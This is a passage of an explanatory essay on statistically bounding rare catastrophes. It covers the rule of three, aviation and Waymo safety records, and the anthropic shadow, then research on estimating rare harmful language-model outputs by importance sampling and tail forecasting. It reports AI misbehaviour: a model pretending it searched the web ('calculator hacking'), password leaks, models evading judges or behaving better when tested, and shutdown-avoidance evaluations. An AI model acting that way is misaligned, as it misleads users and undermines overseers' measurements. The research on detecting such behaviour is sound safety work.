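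After eight weeks of reading and discussion in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the worried group's median estimate had fallen from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' had barely moved, from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. But ordinary events did change some minds. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because policymakers and the public had paid more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

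Narayanan and Kapoor explain why policymakers can't rely on track records to choose which forecasters to trust when the probabilities are very small. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same, except that they say 1% whenever the true probability is lower. It would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scored higher under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore give one-in-a-million risks a probability of 1%, ten thousand times too high, without visibly damaging their record.

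*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, defends using probabilities to hold people accountable for their predictions about AI progress. This is reasonable because those predictions can be checked against outcomes, but a good record on progress is only indirect evidence of skill at predicting catastrophe. A contributor to the discussion of *Arguing against having probabilistic beliefs about events which are unprecedented* takes the middle position that people should give a range of probabilities, and make it wider the less an event resembles past events.

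The essay proposes that rival camps agree on an observable event that would have to come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources without human help. They must also agree in advance to raise their estimates of the risk if they see the event and lower them if they don't. Otherwise each side could interpret the result in its own favour.

The Forecasting Research Institute's participants found a question that comes close to meeting this standard. The question was whether, by 2030, the testing organisation METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics said that real demonstrations of such abilities would make them more concerned, and the worried group said it would be less concerned if none appeared. For a typical pair of opponents, the expected gap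 after learning the answer is about 21.5 percentage points, down from 22.7. This reduction is small, but complete evidential screening would imply no expected reduction at all.

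## What a record without catastrophes can show

A record without catastrophes is evidence against an estimated risk, but its strength depends on the length of the record and the size of the risk. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year would have to reconsider after a thousand safe years, but four should hardly change their mind, because by their own estimate there was a 96% chance of getting through them.

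### The rule of three

Suppose a catastrophe has the same chance, p, of happening in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 100 event-free trials, it gives a limit of 3%, compared with the exact 2.95%.

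If p were above the limit, a run of this length without a catastrophe would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that p is below the limit, because that probability also depends on how plausible each value of p was beforehand. The limit, 3/n, is also not an estimate of p, which could be zero.

If a system poses a risk for as long as it runs, each trial can be one system running for one year. A limit of 1 in 10,000 per system-year then requires about 30,000 system-years without an event, such as 1,000 systems running for 30 years. A limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires 3 billion hours without an event, or about 340,000 years for a single system.

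Aviation regulators use 10⁻⁹ per hour as a ceiling on catastrophic failures in airliners. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why the figure is reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many systems that could fail.

### Testing for one failure in a billion hours

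In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for such a requirement. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies the wait would still be 114 years, and testers can rarely afford more than 10.

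Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed one bug and on 0.08% after they removed six. If the failure rate kept falling at the same pace, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take more than 300,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures usually show up first, so testers have to wait longer and longer for the rest. In one command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the expected time to the next failure less than fourfold. They also cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

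The wait is much shorter for a system that acts rarely but can be tested quickly. If software handles one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, Butler and Finelli's expected wait falls to about 16 months. Researchers who sample an AI model's outputs benefit from the same difference in speed, although a dangerous output is not yet a catastrophe.

Safety standards have had to work around this limit. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for critical software, but says such tests can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability. The airliner guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quote call for good engineering practice instead of a numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could show with enough confidence that a program met such a limit. Under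 British nuclear guidelines, analysts could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs to be safer must have other safeguards.

### What driverless cars have shown

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) does the same calculation for self-driving cars. In 2013, US crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

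If the cars do cause some deaths, measuring the rate takes much longer. Estimating it to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to Kalra and Paddock's lower figure. But that figure applies only to a record without deaths, and Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. The company says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

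The record is already long enough to measure more common harms. Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Kalra and Paddock had calculated that a few million miles could be enough to demonstrate acceptable rates of injuries and crashes, but that deaths would require hundreds of millions.

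The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion about ordinary crashes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes that a person would typically report to the police. According to Carrier Management (2026), this result is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. The human data cover 222 billion miles, but this adds little precision because almost all the uncertainty comes from the much smaller driverless sample.

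Derek Jones, a software engineer, called the 400-year figure "silly" on a system safety mailing list, because nothing limits a company to 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company can show before regulators allow its cars onto the roads in large numbers. A company could collect evidence from 100,000 cars only after regulators had allowed them.

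Both are right. A city can let driverless cars onto its streets, count the crashes and withdraw permission if there are too many, but nobody can safely learn about catastrophes by trial and error.

### How much of the answer comes from the prior

The rule of three uses only the record. A Bayesian analysis also uses a prior, which states how plausible each possible failure rate was before the record began. Littlewood and Strigini describe the prior with two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that the system will run for another t hours without one is:

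((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

If someone starts out thinking every failure rate is equally plausible, this becomes t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing then has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours, but only about a 0.1% chance of running for another million.

Now suppose an engineer wants to conclude, after the same 1,000 hours, that the system has an even chance of lasting a million. A prior with a = 0.5 and b = 332,333 leads to this conclusion, but it already put the chance at 49.9% before the test. The test raised it by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

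A clean record should change people's beliefs more when it is long relative to the expected wait for a catastrophe. Suppose a type of AI system either has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year or cannot cause one at all. The table shows how three people with different priors should respond to a clean record.

| Initial belief that the system is dangerous | After 30 clean system-years | After 3,000 clean system-years |
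|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.7% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 89.7% | 31% |

After 30 system-years, all three have barely changed their beliefs. After 3,000, even the most worried thinks the system is probably safe.

Relying on a prior is legitimate, though a strong prior needs strong evidence of its own. Strigini points out that nobody would develop a self-driving car without many precautions, and those precautions justify some confidence in the car before it has driven at all. For this reason, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to keep an important role in claims about software.

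A developer's past successes provide less of it than one might expect. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all n of its earlier uses, and every success rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the expected chance that it will work next time is:

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Nine successes out of nine give the tenth system a 10/11, or about 91%, chance of success. A 9% chance of falling short is far too high if falling short could mean a catastrophe. Littlewood and Strigini think even this formula is probably optimistic, because it treats the new project as just like the old ones.

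### Why AI records are harder to use

The rule of three assumes that p stays the same from one trial to the next. Suppose AI systems have accumulated 30,000 event-free system-years, but 29,000 of them come from older models that were too weak to cause a catastrophe. The rule gives a limit of 1 in 10,000 per system-year when applied to all 30,000. Only the other 1,000 are evidence about the new model, so its limit is 3 in 1,000, 30 times higher.

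Even a small update can mean that a system has to build its safety record again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a failed repair can make software, and that running the software for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to become confident in a repair. They add that reliability measured in one setting can't be used to predict reliability in another. A chatbot that has answered questions safely for a year still has no safety record as an agent with access to a company's bank account.

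Waymo's figures also combine many versions of its software, because dividing the miles between them would leave too few for each. The combined figures are a reasonable measure of the service's effect so far, but they are weaker evidence about the next version, which Waymo evaluates separately before release. Strigini accepts that conditions rarely stay constant, but thinks the simple calculation is still useful as a best case, because a record that is too short to support a claim under constant conditions is also too short under changing ones.

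Running many copies of a model nominally lengthens its record. Copies deal with different users and tasks, so a year without a catastrophe across thousands of them is real evidence about failures that a single unusual request could cause, but much weaker evidence about failures that would affect every copy at once.

Suppose every copy of a model has a flaw that only a financial crash would trigger, and a crash happens in one year out of 20. A company runs 30,000 copies for a year, and there is no crash. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 per system-year, but the true rate is 1 in 20, which is 500 times higher. The company had a 95% chance of getting this misleading record, because all 30,000 copies depended on the same event and so amounted to a single trial.

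Engineers have made a similar mistake with programs that were much less alike than copies of one model. One way to make software safer is to have separate teams write three versions and let the majority decide each output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together in about three of every trillion runs. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at one run per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. If the failures are not independent, its chance of failing in any hour could be from zero to about 1%.

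Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently by running 27 of them on a million inputs. They found many more shared failures than independence would produce. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so programmers working separately make mistakes in the same places. Copies of an AI model also share their training and internal settings, which are further causes of shared failure.

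A limit per system can also sound more reassuring than it is. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per system-year, a million independent copies would cause about 100 catastrophes a year. To set an upper limit on the risk to the world, it is safer to count years than copies, and only four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The shortcut 3/n is inaccurate for so few trials, but the exact equation gives an upper limit of 53% a year. There may be good reasons to think the risk is far lower, but they would have to come from evidence other than the clean record.

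Statisticians can sometimes estimate the chance of an event that has never happened if it belongs to a large family of similar events that have. Alon Orlitsky, an engineering professor, gave an example at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022). Orlitsky's team predicted terrorist attacks, including in cities that had seen few or none, using a formula that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German codes. The predictions matched the later figures well, but the team had records of more than 50,000 attacks across some 12,000 cities. Orlitsky argued that no such method exists for a single event that either happens or doesn't, such as a nuclear war. An AI catastrophe is more like a nuclear war in this respect than like a terrorist attack.

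### How aviation earned its figures

Large airliners crash so rarely that their record seems to contradict this pessimism. The sociologist John Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that the industry established this reliability through long experience in service, not through tests beforehand. Manufacturers changed their designs slowly, airlines flew the aircraft for enormous numbers of hours, and investigators studied the crashes so that engineers could remove the causes.

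Littlewood and Strigini explain how the record of earlier designs can count as evidence for a new one. If each new design changes only a few parts, and engineers can show that the new parts are better than the old, most of the earlier record still applies. When each version stays in service long enough to build its own record, a series of small improvements can lead to very high reliability that people have good reason to trust. The method fails if the parts interact in ways nobody understands, since strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another. In some large software systems, repairs eventually became as likely to do harm as good.

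Even in aviation, the good safety record of airliners doesn't settle whether a new type is safe. Strigini notes that regulators must decide at certification whether it will be as safe as the others or will be one of the rare types that kill many passengers before engineers correct the design.

AI developers meet few of these conditions. They often replace a model within months, and the new one can differ from its predecessor in ways that nobody fully understands. They could choose to change their systems more slowly, which would make their records more informative. But they could not learn from their worst failures as aviation did. After a plane crash that kills hundreds of people, the industry is still there to investigate it and fix thousands of other aircraft.

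### When a catastrophe would leave no one to record it

Ćirković (2008), in *None Dare Call Them Catastrophes*, points out that geologists will never find traces of a 20-kilometre asteroid hitting Earth in the last million years, because no humans would be alive to find them if one had. Ćirković concludes that people who judge such risks by the past will systematically underestimate them.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named this unobservable region of history the "anthropic shadow". They argued that for events certain to cause human extinction, estimates based on history deserve no confidence. Tegmark and Bostrom had similarly argued in 2005 that if intelligent life takes at least 4.6 billion years to appear, any observers will find that their planet has survived that long, even if disasters sterilise a typical planet every thousand years.

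In 2024 the philosopher Teruji Thomas argued that the shadow creates no such bias. In his view, what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they could not easily have had different evidence, which in itself makes no difference. He accepts that, among histories with survivors, the record tends to make the danger look lower than it is. But survival is also evidence that the danger is low, and he finds that the two effects cancel out.

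A short calculation shows how. Suppose dangerous events, such as large asteroid impacts, happen at an unknown average rate of λ per era, and each has a 10% chance of ending all life. The chance that life survives the era and that its historians count k events is:

(e^(−λ) · λᵏ / k!) × 0.9ᵏ

The part in brackets is the ordinary chance of k events. The factor 0.9ᵏ is the chance of surviving all of them. This factor doesn't depend on λ, so it cancels when historians compare two possible values of λ, and they should draw the same conclusion as if the events had never threatened anyone.

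This formula combines two opposing effects. If λ is 10, survivors will find only 9 events in their past on average, so their record slightly understates the rate. But life has a 37% chance of surviving an era when λ is 10 and only a 14% chance when λ is 20, so the existence of survivors is evidence for the lower rate.

The disagreement is easiest to see when every event is fatal. If a fatal event has a 10% chance of happening on each of 1,000 planets and a 90% chance on each of another 1,000, about 900 of the safer planets and 100 of the more dangerous ones survive. The inhabitants of every surviving planet find no fatal event in their record. If they count their survival as evidence, it favours the safer kind of planet by nine to one. If they take survival as given, because they could not have observed anything else, their record would be the same on either kind of planet, so it is no evidence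 of which kind they live on.

Thomas's argument is stronger. In the example, nine out of ten surviving planets are of the safer kind, and an inhabitant who ignored that would be ignoring useful information. Planets of the safer kind are still more likely to survive, even though no one lives to observe their own planet's destruction.

The choice matters a great deal for asteroids, because life on Earth has survived for nearly four billion years. That record is strong evidence that events able to end all life are rare if Thomas is right, but it provides very little evidence either way if the shadow argument is right.

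For human extinction caused by AI, the choice currently makes much less difference. Someone who accepts the shadow argument can't draw any upper limit from the four years since ChatGPT's release, while someone who follows Thomas can use the usual equation but gets a limit as high as 53% a year. The shadow argument also applies only to harms that would leave nobody to record them. An AI disaster that killed a billion people would leave billions of witnesses, so both sides can treat its absence from the record as ordinary evidence.

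## Estimating rare model behaviour from samples

A developer can ask a model the same question thousands of times, whereas nobody can rerun the four years since ChatGPT's release. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a question on most tries may give a dangerous answer on a few. Taking enough samples to measure how often this happens is expensive.

### Rare answers at scale

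Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one query in a million and receives a million queries a day. It will give one harmful answer a day on average, though some days will have none and others several. The chance of at least one on a given day is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). At that volume, a rate of one harmful answer per million messages would produce about 2,500 harmful answers a day.

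Safety tests often take only one answer per question, which can make a model look much safer than it is. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around their safety training. They collected one "greedy" answer to each request, which a model produces by always choosing the most likely next word. They also collected 10,000 answers with the usual randomness. A separate AI model judged which answers were harmful.

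| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with a harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts a request if even one answer in 10,000 was harmful. The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B therefore means that most of these requests had a small but nonzero chance of a harmful answer, not that most of the answers were harmful.

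### Sampling from an altered model

Importance sampling estimates such small chances with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues alter the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample answers from the altered version, and then correct for the alteration. They change the model's internal activity so that it refuses less readily, but keep it close enough to the original that it can still produce any answer the original could.

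The correction is a weight on each answer. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the chance of the whole answer, and a tester with access to both models can calculate it for each. If p(x) is the original model's chance of giving answer x, q(x) is the altered model's, and h(x) is 1 when the judge flags the answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k samples is:

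(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Suppose a tester takes 500 samples from the altered model, and the judge flags 100 of them. Their average weight is 0.0005, so the original model was typically about 2,000 times less likely to give these answers. The original model's estimated rate of flagged answers is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. In 500 samples from the original model, the tester would expect 0.05 flagged answers and would have a 95% chance of seeing none. If none appeared, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.6%, 60 times the estimated rate.

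If all 100 weights were equal, matching the precision of this estimate by direct sampling would take about 1.25 million answers, 2,500 times as many. In practice the reduction is much smaller, partly because the weights vary and a few large ones can dominate the total. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. Making the altered model more harmful yields more flagged answers but does not necessarily help, because it also moves the model further from the original, which makes the weights vary more.

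For most requests, the estimates closely matched the rates found in 10,000 direct samples per request. But the comparison left out requests for which the direct samples contained no harmful answer, so it provides little evidence about rates far below 1 in 10,000. Some of the published estimates are that low. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, which direct sampling could not realistically confirm.

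### The same weights as for hotline calls

The weights that corrected the child abuse hotline's records come from the same formula. High-risk calls were 40% of all calls but only 100 of the 640 that staff left alone, or 15.6%. Low-risk calls were 60% of all calls and 84.4% of those left alone. Treat all calls as the original model and the calls left alone as the altered one. Each high-risk call then has a weight of 0.4/0.156, or 2.56, and each low-risk call has a weight of 0.6/0.844, or 0.71. The baseline rate is:

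(54 × 0.71 + 50 × 2.56) / 640 ≈ 26%

Inverse-probability weighting gave the same figure. Its weights, 1.11 and 4, were larger only because it divided by all 1,000 calls instead of 640. Researchers who use old records to evaluate new ways of making decisions treat the two methods as one. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives "importance sampling" as another name for inverse propensity scoring.

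The model tester can calculate both probabilities exactly, so unrecorded factors cannot distort the weights. The hotline's analyst had to estimate the chance that staff left each call alone and could not rule out such factors.

Both methods also need overlap, meaning that the altered model must have some chance of giving every harmful answer the original might give. A very small chance technically meets this requirement but may not help much in practice. Suppose the original model gives two kinds of harmful answer, each at a rate of 1 in 10,000, for a true total of 2 in 10,000. The altered model gives the first kind 20% of the time but the second only once in 100,000 answers. In 500 samples, the tester will see about 100 answers of the first kind and almost certainly none of the second. The estimate will then be about 1 in 10,000, half the true rate, and nothing in the samples will look wrong.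 If a rare run does include one answer of the second kind, that answer will have a weight of 10 and push the estimate above 2%, about 100 times too high. The estimates are right on average over many runs, but a tester usually does only one run.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They point out that the altered model may miss harmful answers nobody has seen, even if the weights are steady among those a tester has seen. A developer should therefore be more cautious about a low estimate than its margin of error suggests, especially if the original model could cause harm in many ways.

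### Tests against known probabilities

Researchers can measure how accurate these methods are for very rare events only if they can establish the events' probabilities independently. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often random inputs make a particular token the most likely output in three tiny models. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true rates, then chose tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so direct sampling was unlikely to find even one case.

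Their importance sampling methods searched for inputs that produced the token, but their alternative, activation extrapolation, does not need to find any. Its best version records the model's internal state for each of the 65,536 inputs, splits every state into two parts, and combines each first part with every second part. This gives about 4.3 billion artificial states, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the token. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which may be false.

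Both approaches gave better estimates than direct sampling, and importance sampling gave the best. But a search can fail completely where an extrapolation would work. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a kind of scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating hashes as random. A search might fail in a similar way on a model that misbehaved only when given a secret password.

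Which method is better also depends on whether overestimates or underestimates matter more. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest tokens and so gives an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule could not handle zeros, so they adjusted each method's estimates using the true answers, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu designed a score that allows zeros and a new method that moves the model's internal state towards the rare output in stages. Their method did better than the recombination method on two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could score better because it tends to overestimate. Someone deciding whether a potentially dangerous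 model is safe to release might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates.

More recent methods work on larger models and whole passages of text. Yang and colleagues trained altered versions of GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model, and tested them on more than 300 events with known probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. For chosen tokens that appear at rates below 1 in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after counting training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, about 95% of estimates for such rare events were within a factor of 16 of the truth. That accuracy is impressive, but a chosen token is much easier to define and detect than a harmful plan.

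Liu and colleagues use the original model rather than an altered one. Their method pauses the model partway through many answers and groups the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It copies answers in groups that seem likely to produce the event and drops some from crowded groups, while keeping each group's total weight the same. For example, it might replace an unfinished answer of weight 0.01 with ten copies of weight 0.001 each, which the model then continues separately. Poor grouping makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. The developer can also reuse the samples after changing the definition of a harmful answer, whereas an altered model built for the old definition might rarely produce answers that meet the new one.

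### Forecasting the worst query

An estimate for one query doesn't show what will happen when millions of people phrase their requests differently. Angell and colleagues asked another model to reword each request 25 times without trying to get around the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance that Llama-3.1-8B would answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% under the most harmful rewording. So a developer also needs to know how bad the worst queries will be.

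In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to predict rare behaviour across a much larger number of queries. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. They then extend the trend among the highest probabilities to the larger number of queries using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

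Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the value to expect for the worst of n queries. For large n, the forecast assumes:

ln(1/Q(n)) = C · n⁻ᵏ

Fitting a straight line to the ten highest test results, on a suitable scale, gives the constants C and k. Every tenfold increase in queries then divides the logarithm of 1/Q by the same number. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros falls from six to four, so the logarithm is divided by 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again for each further tenfold increase gives the forecasts in the last two rows.

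| Number of queries | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

To test the rule, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared each forecast with the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. In most tests, they forecast how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence, because they could calculate that probability without generating any answers.

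The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole set of results. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time, so some of the others must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Accuracy improved with longer tests, and forecasts for 90,000 requests based on 900 were within a factor of 10 of the truth 86% of the time.

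In a smaller test closer to real use, they generated answers and searched for a keyword specific to each substance. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid shutdown, although a model's choice between two options may not reliably predict what it would do as an agent.

These forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test. A forecast for a billion queries from a test of 1,000 would extend the line a million-fold, and no one has tested whether it stays straight that far.

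The line can bend much sooner. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to toxic prompts that real users had sent to ChatGPT, and forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. One likely cause of such errors is a kind of query too rare to appear in the test. In an experiment they built to show this, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of queries. A simulated deployment of 891 queries had a 94% chance of containing at least one attack, but a test set of 44 had an 87% chance of containing none, which would leave a forecast based on ordinary queries alone.

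### Training a model to fail predictably

No method can forecast a model's behaviour on rare queries from its behaviour on common ones if the two are unrelated. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model to make its behaviour easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the worst results in deployment from the test results, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error.

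Changing a model to make its unwanted behaviour easier to forecast can also make that behaviour more likely. In one trial without safeguards against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of the unwanted behaviour rose from about 11% to over 50%. The study's main method therefore blocks changes that would improve the forecast by making a query more likely to produce the behaviour.

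In a game where users try to make a small language model reveal a password, this training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, so a typical error shrank about eightfold. Training the model only to leak less cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Both methods lowered the worst leak risk by about the same amount. In a simulated maze with rare traps, this training cut the squared error by a factor of 14, no better than training the agent to score well.

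The first attempts on the toxic prompts damaged the models so badly that they no longer gave normal replies. A gentler version kept the replies normal and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. All the experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Because the training needs samples of the rare queries, it makes known kinds of failure easier to forecast but gives less reason for confidence about kinds that nobody has thought to include.

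Training on a risk score can also make the score less informative. The password score covered only the first token of each reply, so a model could have improved its score by leaking the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by generating 8,064 longer replies from one set of models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model leaked it in none.

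### A flagged answer is not a harm

When applied to safety, most of these methods estimate how often a judge model or a fixed rule would flag an output, on queries like those in the sample. That rate can differ greatly from the rate of harmful answers, because small errors by the judge matter more as the behaviour becomes rarer. Suppose one answer in a million is harmful, and the judge flags every harmful answer but also one harmless answer in 10,000. It will flag about 101 answers per million, of which 100 are harmless. Importance sampling could estimate this flag rate very precisely and still overstate the rate of harmful answers about 100-fold.

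In repeated sampling, the same error rate would give the judge a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 answers to a request, even if the model never answered it harmfully. People can check the flagged answers for such mistakes, but they can't easily find harmful answers that the judge missed. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that the judge doesn't detect. A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave better than it would in use.

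Even a perfect judge of text would not measure harm to people. A dangerous answer leads to harm only if someone acts on it, the information works, and the person could not easily have got it elsewhere. Jones and colleagues' keyword test counted an answer as useful if it mentioned the right word, even if its instructions would not have worked. Harm can also come from answers that no judge would flag, such as a series of innocent-looking replies that someone combines into a plan. To estimate harm from flagged answers, an analyst needs the probability of each later step, which sampling the model does not provide.

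OpenAI has compared some forecasts of model behaviour with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and used a grader model to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations. Across several releases, forecasts from recent conversations were wrong by a factor of 1.75 on average.

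The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. The forecast for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, although they did better for most behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

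This check is useful because it compares forecasts with real use, but it can't detect errors that the grader makes both before and after release. If the grader always misses a certain kind of deception, the measured rate will be close to zero both times, and the forecast will look accurate. The method also replays conversations without importance sampling. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

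### When use changes

The rate of a behaviour depends on both the model and the queries it receives, so the rate can change even if the model does not. Suppose one query in 100,000 uses a trick that gets a harmful answer 10% of the time, and other queries never get one. The overall rate of harmful answers is then one in a million. If the trick spreads online until one query in 100 uses it, the rate rises to one in 1,000. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source, and they did not study attackers who adapt to a model's refusals.

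The choice of queries affects the estimates even when nobody adapts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, without needing to see inside the models. They use another language model to help generate the test prompts, and the estimates vary substantially with the choice of that model. They present the results as a common basis for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

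If a developer knows how use has changed, reweighting the samples can sometimes correct the forecast, as it did for the neighbouring county's calls. In the trick example, a tester who had sampled enough queries containing the trick could multiply the weight of those queries by 1,000. But someone has to notice that the trick has spread, and if nobody had invented it at the time of the test, there are no samples of it to reweight.

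Ordinary changes in how people use a model may be manageable. Williams and colleagues found that differences between old and new conversations caused much smaller errors than differences between the simulation and the real system, such as in how tools behaved. If the simulation had matched the real system perfectly, their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. But they warn against assuming that this will hold when a model gains new abilities, since old conversations may contain nothing that triggers the new failures.

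## Tests of dangerous capabilities as stand-ins for harm

Sampling can estimate how often a model writes something dangerous, and a dangerous-capability evaluation can show what the model is able to do. Both are proxies for harm to people, not measures of it, and proxies have misled courts and hospitals even when the outcomes they stood for were common.

### How researchers caught a bad proxy

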